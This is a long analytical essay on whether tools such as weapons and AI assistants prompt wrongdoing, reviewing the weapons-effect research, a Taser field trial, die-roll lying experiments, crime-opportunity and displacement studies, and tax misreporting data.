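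Retraction Watch's *Prominent video game-violence researcher loses another paper to retraction* describes what changed in the corrected version, published in 2018. Weapons still appeared to affect people's thoughts and how hostile they judged others to be, but the authors could no longer conclude that weapons affected aggressive behaviour. The average effect was now larger for pictures of weapons than for actual weapons, although the theory implies that a real weapon should be the stronger cue. Benjamin told Retraction Watch, "We have no easy explanation for that one." The authors also warned that publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour positive results, had probably inflated some of their averages.

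Researchers still disagree about whether the sight of a weapon increases aggression. The book chapter *The Weapons Effect* concludes that it can, for angry and calm people alike and even with toy guns. But Benjamin (2018), in *I'm so, I'm so unsatisfied*, wrote that "the jury is clearly out" on aggressive behaviour, both in the laboratory and outside it. That judgement carries some weight because Benjamin spent two decades on this research and had good reason to want the effect to be real.

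### Tasers in the City of London

The best evidence from outside the laboratory is a police trial. Between June 2016 and June 2017, researchers randomly chose 400 front-line shifts in the City of London to include an officer with a Taser, and compared them with 400 shifts without one. *The "Less-Than-Lethal Weapons Effect"* (Ariel, Lawes and colleagues, 2019) reports that the officers with Tasers used force 48% more often than officers on shifts without them. Their colleagues on the same shifts who had no Taser used force 19% more often, and the rate for the whole police force rose by 23%.

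Officers drew a Taser only nine times in the year and fired twice, so most of the increase in force must have come from other kinds, such as restraint and handcuffing. Barak Ariel, who led the trial, suggested that suspects became more aggressive when they saw the weapon and that officers responded in kind. Ariel also said in the University of Cambridge's announcement that researchers had replicated the 1967 experiment 78 times, but 78 is the total number of studies in Benjamin's meta-analysis, including those that failed to replicate the result.

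The Police Federation of England and Wales raised several objections in *Federation responds to Cambridge University and City of London Police Taser research*. The Federation represents police officers and wants Tasers for every qualified officer who asks for one, so it isn't neutral, but it is plainly right that some of the counts are too small to support conclusions. Ariel's account depends partly on assaults against officers, and there were six on Taser shifts and three on the others. If each assault were equally likely to fall on either kind of shift, a split at least that uneven would occur about half the time. Complaints from the public were also too few, though they were lower on Taser shifts, with five compared with nine on the others.

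The Federation also argued that controllers send officers with Tasers to the more dangerous incidents. Random assignment of shifts doesn't prevent that, because it happens within a shift, and it could account for much of the 48%. It explains the 23% less well, because if controllers were only moving dangerous calls from one officer to another, the total for the force should have stayed about the same. The result may not hold elsewhere, as the Federation noted, since the City has fewer than 700 officers and an unusual job policing a financial district.

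Even if Tasers did increase the use of force, the trial can't show that the *sight* of them was responsible, because officers on Taser shifts could also use them. An officer with a Taser might step into a fight that he would otherwise have watched until help arrived, because he could use the Taser if he needed to. That would be closer to release. Ariel and colleagues recommended concealing Tasers, and a second trial could test their explanation by comparing hidden Tasers with visible ones. Hiding the weapon should remove most of the increase if suspects are reacting to what they see, but should make little difference if officers are bolder because they are better armed.

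### What the weapon means

The sight of a gun does not affect everyone's thoughts in the same way, and the effect seems to depend on the use that people associate with the gun. *The "Weapons Effect"*, from Science Trends, describes experiments in which pictures of guns primed aggressive thoughts whether a "good guy" or a "bad guy" was holding them. Pictures of the guns that Olympic athletes shoot at targets did not prime such thoughts, even though those guns could also kill someone.

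The association between guns and aggression depends on experience with guns. In three experiments that Bruce Bartholow and colleagues published in 2005, hunters reacted differently to pictures of hunting guns and assault guns. Ridge, Hawk and McCombs (2022), in *Exposure to Firearms May Not Elicit Aggressive Reactions*, surveyed visitors at gun shows and found that people with concealed-carry permits scored lower on aggressive thinking, and target shooters scored lower on hostile emotion. They suggest that long exposure to guns may weaken the effect. These people chose their own involvement with guns, so calmer people may also be more likely to get a permit or take up target shooting.

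Weapons also change how people see whoever is holding them. Moser, Ellk and colleagues (2025), in *Possessing potential weapons (still) heightens anger perception*, showed 476 Americans a photograph of a man who supposedly enjoyed cooking. Half saw him holding a kitchen knife, and half saw him empty-handed with the knife pictured separately beside him. The first group rated his anger at 4.36 on average and the second at 3.64, on a scale that started at 0 for "not at all" angry. Both groups saw a knife, so the association between knives and violence can't easily explain the difference. Moser and colleagues think people are wary of anyone who could hurt them, because failing to notice that an armed man is angry could be very dangerous. The man's pose also differed between the two photographs, as he held the knife out to one side but kept his empty hand down.

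This finding replicates earlier work and is probably more secure than the original weapons effect, but it concerns how observers judge the holder, not how the holder behaves. It might help explain the Taser result if suspects think an armed officer is angry. It is less clear whether people holding weapons also become angrier. In *Subjective affective experience under threat is shaped by environmental affordances*, people who chose to fight a threat rated their anger at 5.24 when they had a weapon and 3.69 when they didn't. Among those who chose not to fight, a weapon made no such difference. Because participants chose for themselves whether to fight, it's hard to say whether the weapon made them angry or whether, among those with a weapon, the angry ones chose to fight.

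Moser and colleagues had also predicted that the man with the knife would seem more dishonest. The ratings, 4.54 with the knife and 4.32 without it, did not differ significantly. A knife is of little use for lying, so people might still be more suspicious of a colleague with an image generator.

### From guns to assistants

An argument from guns to AI tools needs several premises, and some are much weaker than others.

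One premise is that the tool has a dominant association with the bad act. A shotgun brings violence to mind for most people who don't hunt. A general assistant has no comparable association, because people use it for recipes, code, letters and many other things. If the employee with the lost receipt has opened her image generator 500 times to make slides, the sight of it should remind her of slides. The generator is in this respect more like the Olympic pistol than the revolver. The premise fits far better for products sold for evading detection, and it may also fit a general assistant in a school where everyone talks about it as a way to cheat.

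The second premise, that the person is already inclined to do it, is easier to accept. The guns in Wisconsin affected only the men who had just received seven shocks. Many ordinary users have a grievance or a need, such as an employer who won't reimburse $48 without a receipt. If AI tools did have a similar effect, it would probably appear mainly among such people.

Berkowitz and LePage were interested in impulsive acts, and a provoked man can press a shock key several times in a few seconds. Faking a receipt takes longer, which gives the employee time to think better of it. A butler lie, such as "sorry, just saw your message", is more like pressing the key, since people often send one almost without thinking.

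The guns also differed from AI tools in being useless for the task at hand, which made the experiment informative. An image generator may bring forgery to mind, but it also makes forgery easy. If fake receipts increase after a company installs one, the increase could come from the sight of the tool, from its convenience or from both, and counting receipts won't separate these causes. The Taser trial has the same problem.

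Finally, the argument holds only if seeing a gun makes people behave more aggressively, and more than fifty years of research hasn't established that it does. The weapons effect is therefore a poor reason to expect that just having a general assistant available will make people more dishonest.

AI tools may still prompt deception. In a priming experiment, the cue is supposed to work through associations that people don't notice. But a person who wants an excuse and sees a button marked "Write an excuse" learns that she can have one, and she can consciously decide to use it. Failures to replicate priming studies are no reason to doubt that people sometimes act on such reminders.

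### An experiment with an assistant

The Wisconsin design would be fairly easy to adapt. Participants would do a dull task online for an agreed fee. The researchers would then pay half of them in full and give the other half less, with a flimsy excuse. This underpayment would replace the seven shocks. Next, everyone would roll a die in private and earn a bonus for reporting a six. The space beside the reporting box would be blank or show a calculator, a general AI assistant or an assistant with a button marked "Write an excuse". The calculator would replace the badminton racquets. Lying about a die roll doesn't require software, so if people reported more sixes when the screen showed an assistant, its convenience could not be the reason.

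A second experiment would use a task where the assistant does help, such as writing an expense claim. The researchers would vary separately whether participants could see the assistant and whether they could use it. Some would have a visible assistant that was switched off, and others would have a working one with no icon, which they could open with a keyboard shortcut learned earlier. This comparison, which the Taser trial lacked, would show how much of any increase in deception came from seeing the assistant and how much from being able to use it.

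Participants would have to say at the end what they thought the study was about. The researchers should decide in advance what to do with those who guessed correctly, so that they can't later use participants' suspicion to explain away a disappointing average, as Carlson and colleagues may have done.

They would also need many more people than Berkowitz and LePage had. Suppose 20% of those who don't roll a six claim one anyway, and the sight of the assistant raises this to 25%. The share of participants reporting a six would rise from 33.3% to 37.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the researchers would need about 2,100 people in each group, or roughly 16,500 for the eight groups in the first experiment.

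The weapons studies cannot replace this experiment because they all showed people a weapon rather than an AI tool. Studies in which people let an AI report die rolls for them come closer, but their participants delegate the reporting to the tool, which changes much more than what they see. If the general assistant made no difference and the one with the button increased cheating, designers would have more reason to worry about the wording of buttons than about whether an assistant is on the screen.

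## How many people cheat when they can

A convenient tool can increase deception only among people who would deceive if it were easy enough, so it matters how many of them there are. Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May made the first large attempt to count them, by giving about 11,000 American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal. In one test from their *Studies in Deceit* (1928), pupils sat an exam and the researchers secretly recorded their answers. The pupils then marked their own papers using an answer key, so any changed answer was a sign of cheating.

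Supervision made a difference. Time magazine reported a talk in which May described tests of 245 pupils at a public school in Manhattan. When teachers watched so closely that cheating was practically impossible, 3% of the pupils still cheated. When the teachers left the room or stopped paying attention, the cheats began passing notes.

Hartshorne and May are best known for finding that children's honesty on one kind of test only weakly predicted their honesty on another. The average correlation between different kinds of test was only about 0.23, where 0 means that one test doesn't help predict another and 1 means that it predicts it perfectly. A child who copied from an answer key might well leave money alone. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty depends more on the situation than on a general character trait, and philosophers such as John Doris have since used the finding to argue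 that people lack the stable virtues Aristotle described.

But the correlation is low partly because a single test reveals so little. By the standard formula for combining tests, a child's total score on nine such tests would correlate at about 0.73 with the same child's total on another nine. A person's long record is therefore a fairly good guide to honesty, and much better than a single act. Even so, an employee who has never padded an expense claim might still fake a receipt.

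### A die that only one person sees

Most recent studies avoid identifying individual liars. In *Lies in Disguise*, Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008) introduced the die-roll task, which measures lying only across a group. They ran it with students in Zurich at the end of other experiments. Each student rolled a die in private and typed in the result. A reported roll of one to five paid that number of Swiss francs (each worth about 80 American cents at the time), and a six paid nothing.

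The experimenters stayed out of the room. They also invited the students to roll again as often as they liked, supposedly to check that the die was fair, although only the first roll counted. The die on the desk therefore didn't show what a student had rolled first, and anyone who wanted a better number could report a later roll instead.

The table gives the reports of the 389 students who were doing the task for the first time.

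| Payoff claimed | Expected if everyone was honest | Actual reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0 francs (a six) | 16.7% | 6.4% |
| 1 franc | 16.7% | 7.2% |
| 2 francs | 16.7% | 11.6% |
| 3 francs | 16.7% | 12.6% |
| 4 francs | 16.7% | 27.2% |
| 5 francs | 16.7% | 35.0% |

About 65 of the 389 students should have rolled a six, but only 25 reported one. If nobody claimed a six falsely, which would have cost them money, then about 40 of the 65 lied and 25, or 39%, told the truth. Since the rolls were random, about 39% of all the students would presumably have told the truth even after the worst roll. Chance alone makes this estimate uncertain by about 15 percentage points in either direction, because it rests on so few people.

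A similar calculation gives the share who would always claim the maximum. The share of students who reported five francs was 18.3 percentage points higher than honest reporting would produce. Those extra claims came from the 83.3% of students whose roll was worth less, so about 22% of that group claimed five. At least 39% of all the students were therefore neither fully honest nor willing to claim the maximum every time. Some of them would lie only after a bad roll, and others claimed four francs instead of five, which is why four was also over-reported.

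Headline figures from this task are easy to misread because they can count different groups. Claims of four and five francs together exceeded the share expected from honest reports by 29 points, so at least 29% of all the students must have lied, give or take some luck with the dice. Among students who rolled a six, 61% lied. The first figure is lower because it includes students who rolled a five and had no reason to lie.

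Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi tried several variations. Tripling the payoffs made no significant difference, and neither did using sealed envelopes so that no one could learn what any individual had claimed. In another version, 34 students chose how much to take without rolling a die. Five took less than the maximum, although taking it all would not have been dishonest. Some of the restraint in the main task may therefore come from a wish not to look greedy.

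Experience mattered more. Among 111 students who took part twice, the share claiming four or five francs rose from 52% to 77%. Perhaps they worried less about being caught the second time, which would be a fall in the expected penalty *e*. Or lying may not have occurred to some of them the first time. When Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi asked people to guess what others had reported, 12 of the 41 newcomers predicted an even spread, as if nobody would lie, but none of the 19 people who had done the task before did. This suggests that *q*, the chance that someone thinks of cheating, can be well below 1 even when an experimenter has made cheating easy.

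### How much money people leave

Researchers have since repeated the task around the world. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 studies in which people reported the result of a die roll, coin toss or similar draw that only they could see. The studies covered 44,390 people in 47 countries, including children, bankers and nuns.

To compare the studies, the researchers put every report on a scale where 0 is the average payoff for honest people and 1 is the highest payoff available. The average was 0.234, so people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. If the top payment is a dollar and honest reporting would earn 50 cents on average, people typically receive 62 cents. The Zurich students claimed more than average, at about 0.41 when calculated from the figures in the table.

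The size of the reward made little difference. The maximum gain from lying ranged from a few cents to $50, and an extra dollar raised or lowered the average report by at most 0.005. The employee in the lost receipt example, whose lunch cost close to $50, had a fixed moral discomfort worth $15. If discomfort were fixed, many more people should lie for $50 than for 50 cents. For many people, discomfort seems to grow with the gain or to be worth far more than $50.

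Abeler and colleagues tested what limits lying in experiments with more than 1,600 people, who drew from an urn and reported the result. When the share of winning draws rose from 10% to 60%, the share of people who lied to claim a win rose by almost 30 percentage points. A false claim is less suspicious when many people really do win. People also lied less when a computer made the draw and the experimenters could look up the true result, even though a double-blind procedure protected them from any consequences.

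Abeler and colleagues concluded that people want both to be honest and to look honest. The urn experiment suggests that a tool could lower *m* just by making a lie look honest. A convincing fake receipt looks like the ones honest colleagues submit every week. The employee who submits it still knows she lied, but she can expect nobody to question it.

A third experiment tested whether people lie more when they think others do. The researchers described different imaginary results, which shifted by more than 20 percentage points people's beliefs about how many others would claim the high payoff. This did not change what people reported. But everyone in the experiment already had an easy way to lie, so it can't show whether hearing about other people's cheating gives people the idea to cheat.

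### Rates from four tasks

*The Truth About Lies* (Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, 2019), the largest analysis of this research, includes two other tasks. In a sender–receiver game, one player knows which of two options pays the other player more, and sends a message that may be true or false. In a matrix task, people search grids of numbers for pairs that add up to 10 and report how many grids they solved. The abstract mentions 565 experiments with 44,050 choices, but the analysis covers 558 experiments.

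| Task | The lie | Share of people who lied | Share of the possible gain they took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender–receiver game | Sending a false message | 51% | 51% |
| Coin flip | Claiming the winning side | 30% | 31% |
| Die roll | Claiming a better number | 52% | 30% |
| Matrix task | Claiming unsolved grids | 48% | 17% |

The rates for coin flips and die rolls are estimates for people who got a bad result and so had a reason to lie. About as many people lied in the matrix task as in the die-roll task, but those in the matrix task exaggerated much less. One reason may be that very high scores are hard to believe. In 91% of the matrix experiments, no participant really solved every grid. Some false reports may be honest mistakes, since people can miscount or wrongly think they have found a pair.

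The tasks also differ in how obvious they make the option of lying. A sender chooses between a true message and a false one, so nobody can overlook the false one. Gerlach and colleagues point out that in the other tasks, people first have to realise that they can misreport. They suggest this might explain why workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, many of whom take paid surveys every day, appeared more dishonest than people on other platforms. In the table, senders lie about as often as people rolling dice, although they should lie most often if noticing the option were all that mattered. A sender's lie also takes money from another player, which presumably deters some senders, so the two influences could be cancelling out.

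These averages may be unreliable. Gerlach and colleagues found signs of publication bias in almost all their measures, and correcting for it lowered the matrix figure considerably. Unlike Abeler and colleagues, they found that the size of the reward affected dishonesty.

### Nuns and chocolates

Joe, Leif and Uri (2023), the behavioural scientists who run the blog Data Colada, think it is a mistake to average such studies at all. In *Meaningless Means #3*, they re-examined some of the experiments behind the difference between coin flips and die rolls. In one paper, people were offered a Lindt chocolate for reporting the white side of a coin. The paper covered three versions of the experiment in each of 16 countries, so the analysis counted it as 48 separate experiments. People lied in 18% of cases on average, perhaps because many of them didn't care about the chocolate. Counting the paper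 once would raise the average rate of lying for coin flips from 30% to 35%.

At the other extreme, some experiments had a recorded lying rate of 100%. In one, 60 people each tossed a coin four times and earned a euro for each tail they reported. Nobody reported zero tails, so the formula gave a rate of 100%. But only about four people should have tossed no tails, and a rate based on four people could easily be far off.

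In a different experiment with a recorded cheating rate of 100%, German students chose between two games. They could roll a die in front of the experimenter for a chance at two euros, or roll in private for one euro. Only someone who planned to cheat had a reason to prefer the private game, and everyone who chose it cheated. The share of students who chose it, 47%, is more useful than the 100% figure. Those students went looking for a chance to cheat, so they are a poor guide to what people do when they come across one by accident.

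Joe and colleagues argued that an average like this has no real meaning, because it depends on which experiments researchers happened to run. A few more die-roll studies like the one with Franciscan nuns, in which none of the 12 nuns claimed either of the two best results, would have lowered the rate. Gerlach and colleagues accepted several corrections and sent the journal a new data file. They replied that the gap between coin flips (about 30% lying) and die rolls (about 50%) remained, but agreed that only controlled experiments could explain it.

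The objection seems right but limited. There is no single rate at which people cheat, and nobody should use 52% to predict how many employees will fake receipts. But the objection weakens the broader finding that many people turn down easy money much less, since that pattern appears in almost every study, whether the participants are students, bankers or nuns.

In *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research*, Bartoš (2024) collected 286 statistical tests from 99 of the articles that Gerlach and colleagues had used. He estimated that 38% of the significant results would be significant again if someone repeated the studies exactly, with a plausible range from 26% to 49%. He also estimated that about 8% of all the tests researchers had run, including unpublished ones, should have produced a significant result, compared with the 69% of published tests that did. Bartoš coded the tests alone,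 but his conclusions changed little when he replaced a quarter of them with simulated results from well-run studies.

He was examining tests of hypotheses, such as whether a reminder or setting changes how much people cheat. Journals have an obvious reason to prefer a study in which the reminder works, but less reason to prefer one in which 55% of people lie about a die roll over one in which 45% do. His results should therefore make us more sceptical of findings about what makes people cheat than of estimates of how many people do.

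### Cheating and self-image

Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely introduced the matrix task in 2008 to test an influential theory about why people cheat only a little. They argued that people want money but also want to think of themselves as honest, so they cheat only as much as they can while still seeing themselves that way. Taking credit for one extra grid is easier to excuse than claiming all 20. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi recount that participants who could cheat reported about 10% more correct answers on average, and that nobody claimed a perfect score.

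The theory predicts that people will cheat less when reminded of their moral standards. In the best-known experiment, some participants first tried to recall the Ten Commandments and others recalled ten books they had read at school. Among those who could cheat, the commandments group reported solving 1.45 fewer grids. Bruno Verschuere and colleagues (2018) coordinated 25 laboratories that repeated the experiment with 5,786 people. In their main analysis, which covered 19 of the laboratories, the commandments group reported 0.11 *more* grids, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

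This removes the best-known evidence for the theory but doesn't refute it, since people might still protect their self-image even if recalling the commandments doesn't remind them of it. The die rolls fit the theory fairly well, since many people lied by less than they could have, and hiding their claims from the experimenter made no significant difference. But people may also keep their lies small because others wouldn't believe bigger ones, as the matrix scores suggest, or because they don't want to seem greedy. The urn experiments showed that appearances matter, which a theory based only on self-image would not predict.

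Two data scandals have also damaged the field. In 2012, Ariely, Mazar, Francesca Gino and two colleagues reported that people are more honest on a form if they sign it before filling it in rather than after. Kristal and colleagues, including the original authors, could not replicate this in 2020. In 2021, Data Colada published evidence that someone had fabricated the data in one of the original experiments, on the mileage drivers reported to a car insurer, and the journal retracted the 2012 paper. In 2023, Data Colada alleged that data in several of Gino's other papers had been falsified, and more retractions followed. Ariely and Gino deny falsifying data.

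The pooled die-roll results don't depend on Ariely's or Gino's work. Roughly 6% of the people in Abeler and colleagues' data came from papers that either of them co-wrote. If those people had averaged 0, removing them would raise the overall figure from 0.234 to about 0.25. If they had averaged 1, removing them would lower it to about 0.19. Either way, people would still be giving up at least three-quarters of the possible gain.

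Claims about simple ways to make people honest, such as having them sign at the top of a form or giving them moral reminders, have held up much worse. Having an AI assistant show users a line about honesty before it helps with an expense claim would rely on the weakest part of this research.

### Who does the lying

An average of 50% could mean that half of people always lie or that everyone lies half the time. The students who took part twice in Zurich provide some evidence about which is right. Twenty-five of them reported a low payoff (three francs or less) the second time. Their reports from the first session were spread almost evenly across the six numbers, as honest reports should be. Honest people also roll fours and fives, so the total number of honest students was probably about 50% higher, or about a third of those who returned. A sizeable minority seem to tell the truth even when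 they have had time to think about lying.

Lying rates differ only modestly by age and sex. *Meta-Analysis on the Psychology of Lying*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the work by Gerlach and colleagues, reports that 42% of men and 38% of women lied in the experiments. The estimated rate was about 47% at age 20 and 35% at age 60. The age figures compare different people, so they can't show that individuals become more honest as they get older. The analysis found no sign that business students lie more than others.

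Everyday lies are much more unevenly distributed. Kim Serota, Timothy Levine and Franklin Boster (2010) asked 1,000 Americans how many lies they had told in the past 24 hours. The average was 1.65, but 60% said they had told none, and 5% told nearly half of all the lies. If everyone lied at the same average rate, with only chance variation from day to day, about 19% would have told none that day.

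Some of that unevenness may come from people's circumstances. A receptionist who shields a manager from callers has more occasion to lie than a night watchman. Frequent liars may also be more willing to admit it, and the survey counted white lies that nobody was paid to tell. Still, it seems that a small group does much of the everyday lying, and that a much larger group will lie a little when an experimenter makes lying easy and profitable.

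These groups should respond differently to an AI tool. Prolific liars already have methods that work, so many of their AI-assisted deceptions will be substitution. The people who stay honest after rolling a six twice are unlikely to start forging receipts just because a tool cuts the time from an hour to a minute. Most cases of release and prompting should come from the people in between, whose honesty depends on how easy, tempting and believable the lie is. They made up at least 39% of the students in Zurich, but the share could be quite different if the gain changed or the lie were more serious.

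### Opportunity for everyone

Nearly all these experiments give every participant the opportunity to cheat, which limits what we can learn from them about tools. Everybody in a die-roll study can lie with no effort and practically no risk, so the results show how many people find a small gain worth the discomfort of lying, provided the idea occurs to them. To learn what an extra opportunity does, researchers would have to give it to some people and not to others.

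Abeler and colleagues cite several studies in which people who claimed more in such tasks also tended to cheat more in real life. But rates of cheating can differ a great deal between the laboratory and other settings. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi mention a study of newspapers sold from unattended boxes, in which customers paid on average only a third of the price. Those customers were much less honest than participants in most die-roll experiments, perhaps because taking a newspaper without paying requires no false statement.

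A few experiments randomise who has the opportunity to cheat. In some versions of the matrix task, experimenters randomly assign participants either to mark their own work or to hand it in for marking. The difference between the two groups' average scores estimates how much the self-marking group cheated. Education Week (2011) describes a similar experiment with a ten-question quiz, in which participants who had an answer key they were not supposed to use scored much higher than those without one.

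Both groups then predicted their scores on a second test, where cheating was impossible. Those who had been given the answer key expected to do much better than they did, as if they had mistaken its answers for their own knowledge. A student who reads an AI draft before writing her essay might make the same mistake and never think of what she did as cheating. But Ariely and Gino co-authored the study, so the finding needs support from other researchers.

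Even these designs don't settle whether a new tool increases deception. The control group had no way to cheat, so any cheating in the other group counted as an increase and could not be replacing an older method of cheating. By contrast, an employee without an image generator can still download a receipt template, borrow a colleague's receipt or add a few miles to her travel claim.

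## What happens to wrongdoing when opportunities are added or removed

Outside the laboratory, opportunities to do wrong often change for reasons unrelated to honesty. Manufacturers make lighter televisions, which are easier to steal, or a government starts fining motorcyclists who ride without helmets, which makes a thief without one more likely to be stopped. Criminologists can then compare the number of thefts before and after the change. Most of their evidence concerns stolen property, but some concerns fraud and false tax returns, which are closer to the fake receipt.

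### Opportunity as a cause of crime

In 1979, the sociologists Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson proposed routine activity theory, which explains changes in crime by the everyday movements of people and goods. A typical theft requires a likely offender and a suitable target in the same place, without a "capable guardian", meaning anyone whose presence would discourage the theft. The guardian is more often a neighbour or colleague than a police officer. According to the theory, crime can rise even if no more people are inclined to commit it.

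In *Opportunity Makes the Thief*, Felson and Clarke (1998) used the theory to explain why burglary rose in the United States and western Europe in the 1960s and 1970s. More women had taken full-time jobs, which left more homes empty during the day, and household electronics had become light enough to carry away. They report that the best predictor of a year's burglary rate was the weight of the smallest television on sale that year. Many other things changed steadily over those decades, so the correlation is only suggestive.

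They also called opportunity a "root cause" of crime because nobody can commit a crime without the physical opportunity. This argument is weak. Every house fire needs oxygen, but oxygen doesn't explain why one house burned down and the house next door didn't. And since every completed theft involved an opportunity by definition, no evidence could count against the claim. Their claim that easy opportunities tempt people into crimes they would not otherwise commit is more useful because evidence could disprove it.

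Researchers can't ethically create burglaries to test this, but they can create smaller temptations. Felson and Clarke describe experiments in which researchers scattered stamped, addressed letters in the street. People who found a letter were less likely to post it if it contained money.

The criminologist Donald Cressey, who interviewed imprisoned embezzlers for *Other People's Money* (1953), treated opportunity as one of three conditions for fraud. Accountants now teach a version of this as the "fraud triangle" of pressure, opportunity and rationalisation. The employee with the lost receipt meets all three, because she is $48 short, has an image generator open and can tell herself that the lunch really took place. In the earlier formula, pressure raises the gain g, rationalisation lowers the moral discomfort m, and opportunity lowers the effort k or the expected penalty e.

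In Cressey's own version of the opportunity condition, embezzlers *realise* they can secretly solve their problem by abusing their position. That is closer to q, the chance that the option comes to mind. But his interviews can't show how much each condition matters, because they left out bookkeepers who had the same money troubles and access to the accounts but stayed honest.

The rival view, which Felson and Clarke summarise as "bad will out", is that motivated offenders will find another way. If one opportunity disappears, offenders may switch to another place, time, target, method or type of crime, which criminologists call displacement. A change of method is the most relevant here because it includes substitution, as when a student who used to buy essays gets a chatbot to write them.

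Looking back on this research in 2012, Clarke explained why the dispute depends on whether crime is displaced. If opportunity only determines when and where a crime happens, removing it should move the crime elsewhere, but if opportunity is a cause, removing it should prevent some crime.

### Steering locks and helmets

Steering locks provided an early test of whether removing an opportunity for crime reduces it or moves it elsewhere. When England required the locks on new cars only, thieves turned to older cars. When Germany required them on all cars, old and new, car theft fell immediately and stayed down. The two results are compatible if thieves weigh the alternatives, since they could usually find an older car without a lock nearby in England but not in Germany.

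The motorcycle evidence is stronger. In 1980, West Germany introduced on-the-spot fines for riding without a helmet. The fines were meant to improve safety, but they also made anyone who stole a motorcycle on impulse and rode off without a helmet likely to attract attention. Felson and Clarke give yearly theft counts from 1980 to 1986, including these three.

| Year | Motorcycles stolen | Cars stolen | Bicycles stolen |
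|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 153,153 | 64,131 | 358,865 |
| 1983 | 118,550 | 82,211 | 415,398 |
| 1986 | 54,208 | 70,245 | 301,890 |

Motorcycle thefts fell by almost 99,000 a year, or 65%. A thief who planned ahead could have complied with the law by bringing a helmet, so the size of the fall suggests that many thieves had not planned their thefts.

Even if displacement explained all the extra car thefts in 1986 compared with 1980, it would account for only 6% of the drop in motorcycle thefts. The 1983 figures alone would have suggested much more displacement. By then, motorcycle thefts had fallen by about 35,000 and car thefts had risen by about 18,000, as if half of the would-be motorcycle thieves had switched to cars. But over the next three years, motorcycle thefts fell by another 64,000, and thefts of cars and bicycles also fell. A general decline in theft may have contributed to this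 later fall, but it can't explain all of it, because motorcycle thefts fell by 54% after 1983, compared with 15% for cars and 27% for bicycles.

Other evidence that Clarke cites is less decisive. In Britain, a car was 225 times more likely to be stolen from a public car park than from its owner's garage over the same length of time. Clarke takes this as strong evidence that easy opportunities cause theft. But a thief determined to steal a car would also choose the car park, so we can't infer from the comparison how many thefts would have happened if every car had been in a garage.

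### How often crime moves

The best-known review, *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009), examined 102 evaluations of measures that made particular crimes harder, riskier or less rewarding. According to Clarke, 68 found no displacement, which leaves 34, or a third, that found some. In 39 evaluations (38%), crime also fell beyond the places or targets the measure covered, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits.

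Felson and Clarke give several examples of diffusion. A bus company in the north of England put cameras on five of its 80 double-deckers, and vandalism by schoolchildren fell across the whole fleet. A university library in Wisconsin put alarm tags on its books, and people also stole fewer of its untagged videocassettes. Offenders often seem to overestimate how far a new measure reaches.

The figures often given in summaries of the review, 26% for displacement and 27% for diffusion, are shares of individual checks, and one evaluation could include many checks. *The Evidence on Displacement*, from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, breaks them down by type.

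| What might have changed | Checks | Found displacement | Found diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

Nearly half of the checks looked for crime that had moved to another place, and only 49 looked for a change of method, so there is little evidence on the type of displacement that matters most for a question about tools. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers recorded whether there was evidence "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, which is a weaker standard than showing that either had occurred.

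Evaluators may also have missed some displacement. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing warns that offenders may switch to crimes that are harder to detect, such as internet fraud. Similarly, a company that counted only fake receipts after tightening its checks would miss employees who had begun overstating their mileage.

Still, displacement would have to be very large to cancel out the benefits, and the reviews suggest it usually isn't. In 13 of the studies, Guerette and Bowers could compare how much crime moved to another place with how much was prevented, and on average less moved. An earlier Dutch review of 55 studies found no displacement in 22 and only partial displacement in the other 33. Many of the people who did and summarised this research also promote the prevention methods it supports, which is a reason for some caution about the exact percentages.

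Displacement also depends on who the offenders are. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing expects that when a measure blocks offenders' usual method, career criminals will look for new targets or learn new skills, while opportunistic offenders will give up. Ordinary users of AI tools are more like the opportunists.

### Foil coins and cloned phones

Some of the cases involve deception. On the London Underground, people wrapped 10p coins in silver foil and used them in ticket machines as 50p coins. At the peak, the machines took in almost 95,000 of these a month. After the Underground modified the machines to reject them, fake £1 coins began to appear, and officials thought the fraud had simply shifted to those.

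Clarke and colleagues found that people had not simply switched from foil-wrapped coins to fake £1 coins. The fake £1 coins turned up at stations that had not had the foil-wrapped ones, and making them took metalworking skill and equipment, whereas any schoolchild could wrap a coin in foil. There were also fewer than 3,500 a month, so even if all of them had been displacement, they would have replaced less than 4% of the original fraud. Image generators have made the opposite change to receipts, which used to take skill to forge and are now easy to fake.

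New identity checks in Sweden greatly reduced cheque fraud, and researchers found no sign that offenders had switched to the other crimes they considered plausible substitutes. In the United States, fraudsters copied the identities of mobile phones to make calls without paying, which cost as much as $800 million in 1996. Phone companies then changed their systems and eliminated the problem. Clarke reports no displacement to the next most common phone fraud, which was opening an account with false identification. The lack of displacement is more surprising here than for foil-wrapped coins, because copying a phone's identity took some effort and the people who did it were presumably fairly motivated.

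### Income that someone else reports

Tax returns provide a larger test, with lies that many ordinary people could tell. American employers report each worker's wages to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), so a worker who understates her wages contradicts a figure the IRS already has. A plumber whose customers pay in cash can enter a false number just as easily, but the IRS has no such figure to compare it with, so the lie is likely to go unnoticed.

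People misreport a much larger share of their income when third parties report little or none of it to the IRS. Johnson's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* puts the accuracy of reported wages and salaries at 99%, which implies a misreporting rate of about 1%. The rate is about 55% for income with little or no third-party reporting, such as some business, farm and rental income. According to CRFB's *IRS Estimates a $606 Billion Tax Gap for 2022*, this second category accounts for $179 billion of the $381 billion that individuals underpay by understating their income tax.

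These rates measure money, so they don't mean that 55% of self-employed people cheat. They also include honest mistakes, which are easier to make in a plumber's accounts than when reporting wages. Wages also differ from business income in that employers usually deduct tax before paying them. The IRS (2024) finds that compliance is higher when a third party reports the income, and higher still when someone also withholds the tax. Its projections for 2022 rest largely on audits of returns from 2014 to 2016, so they can't show any effect of generative AI.

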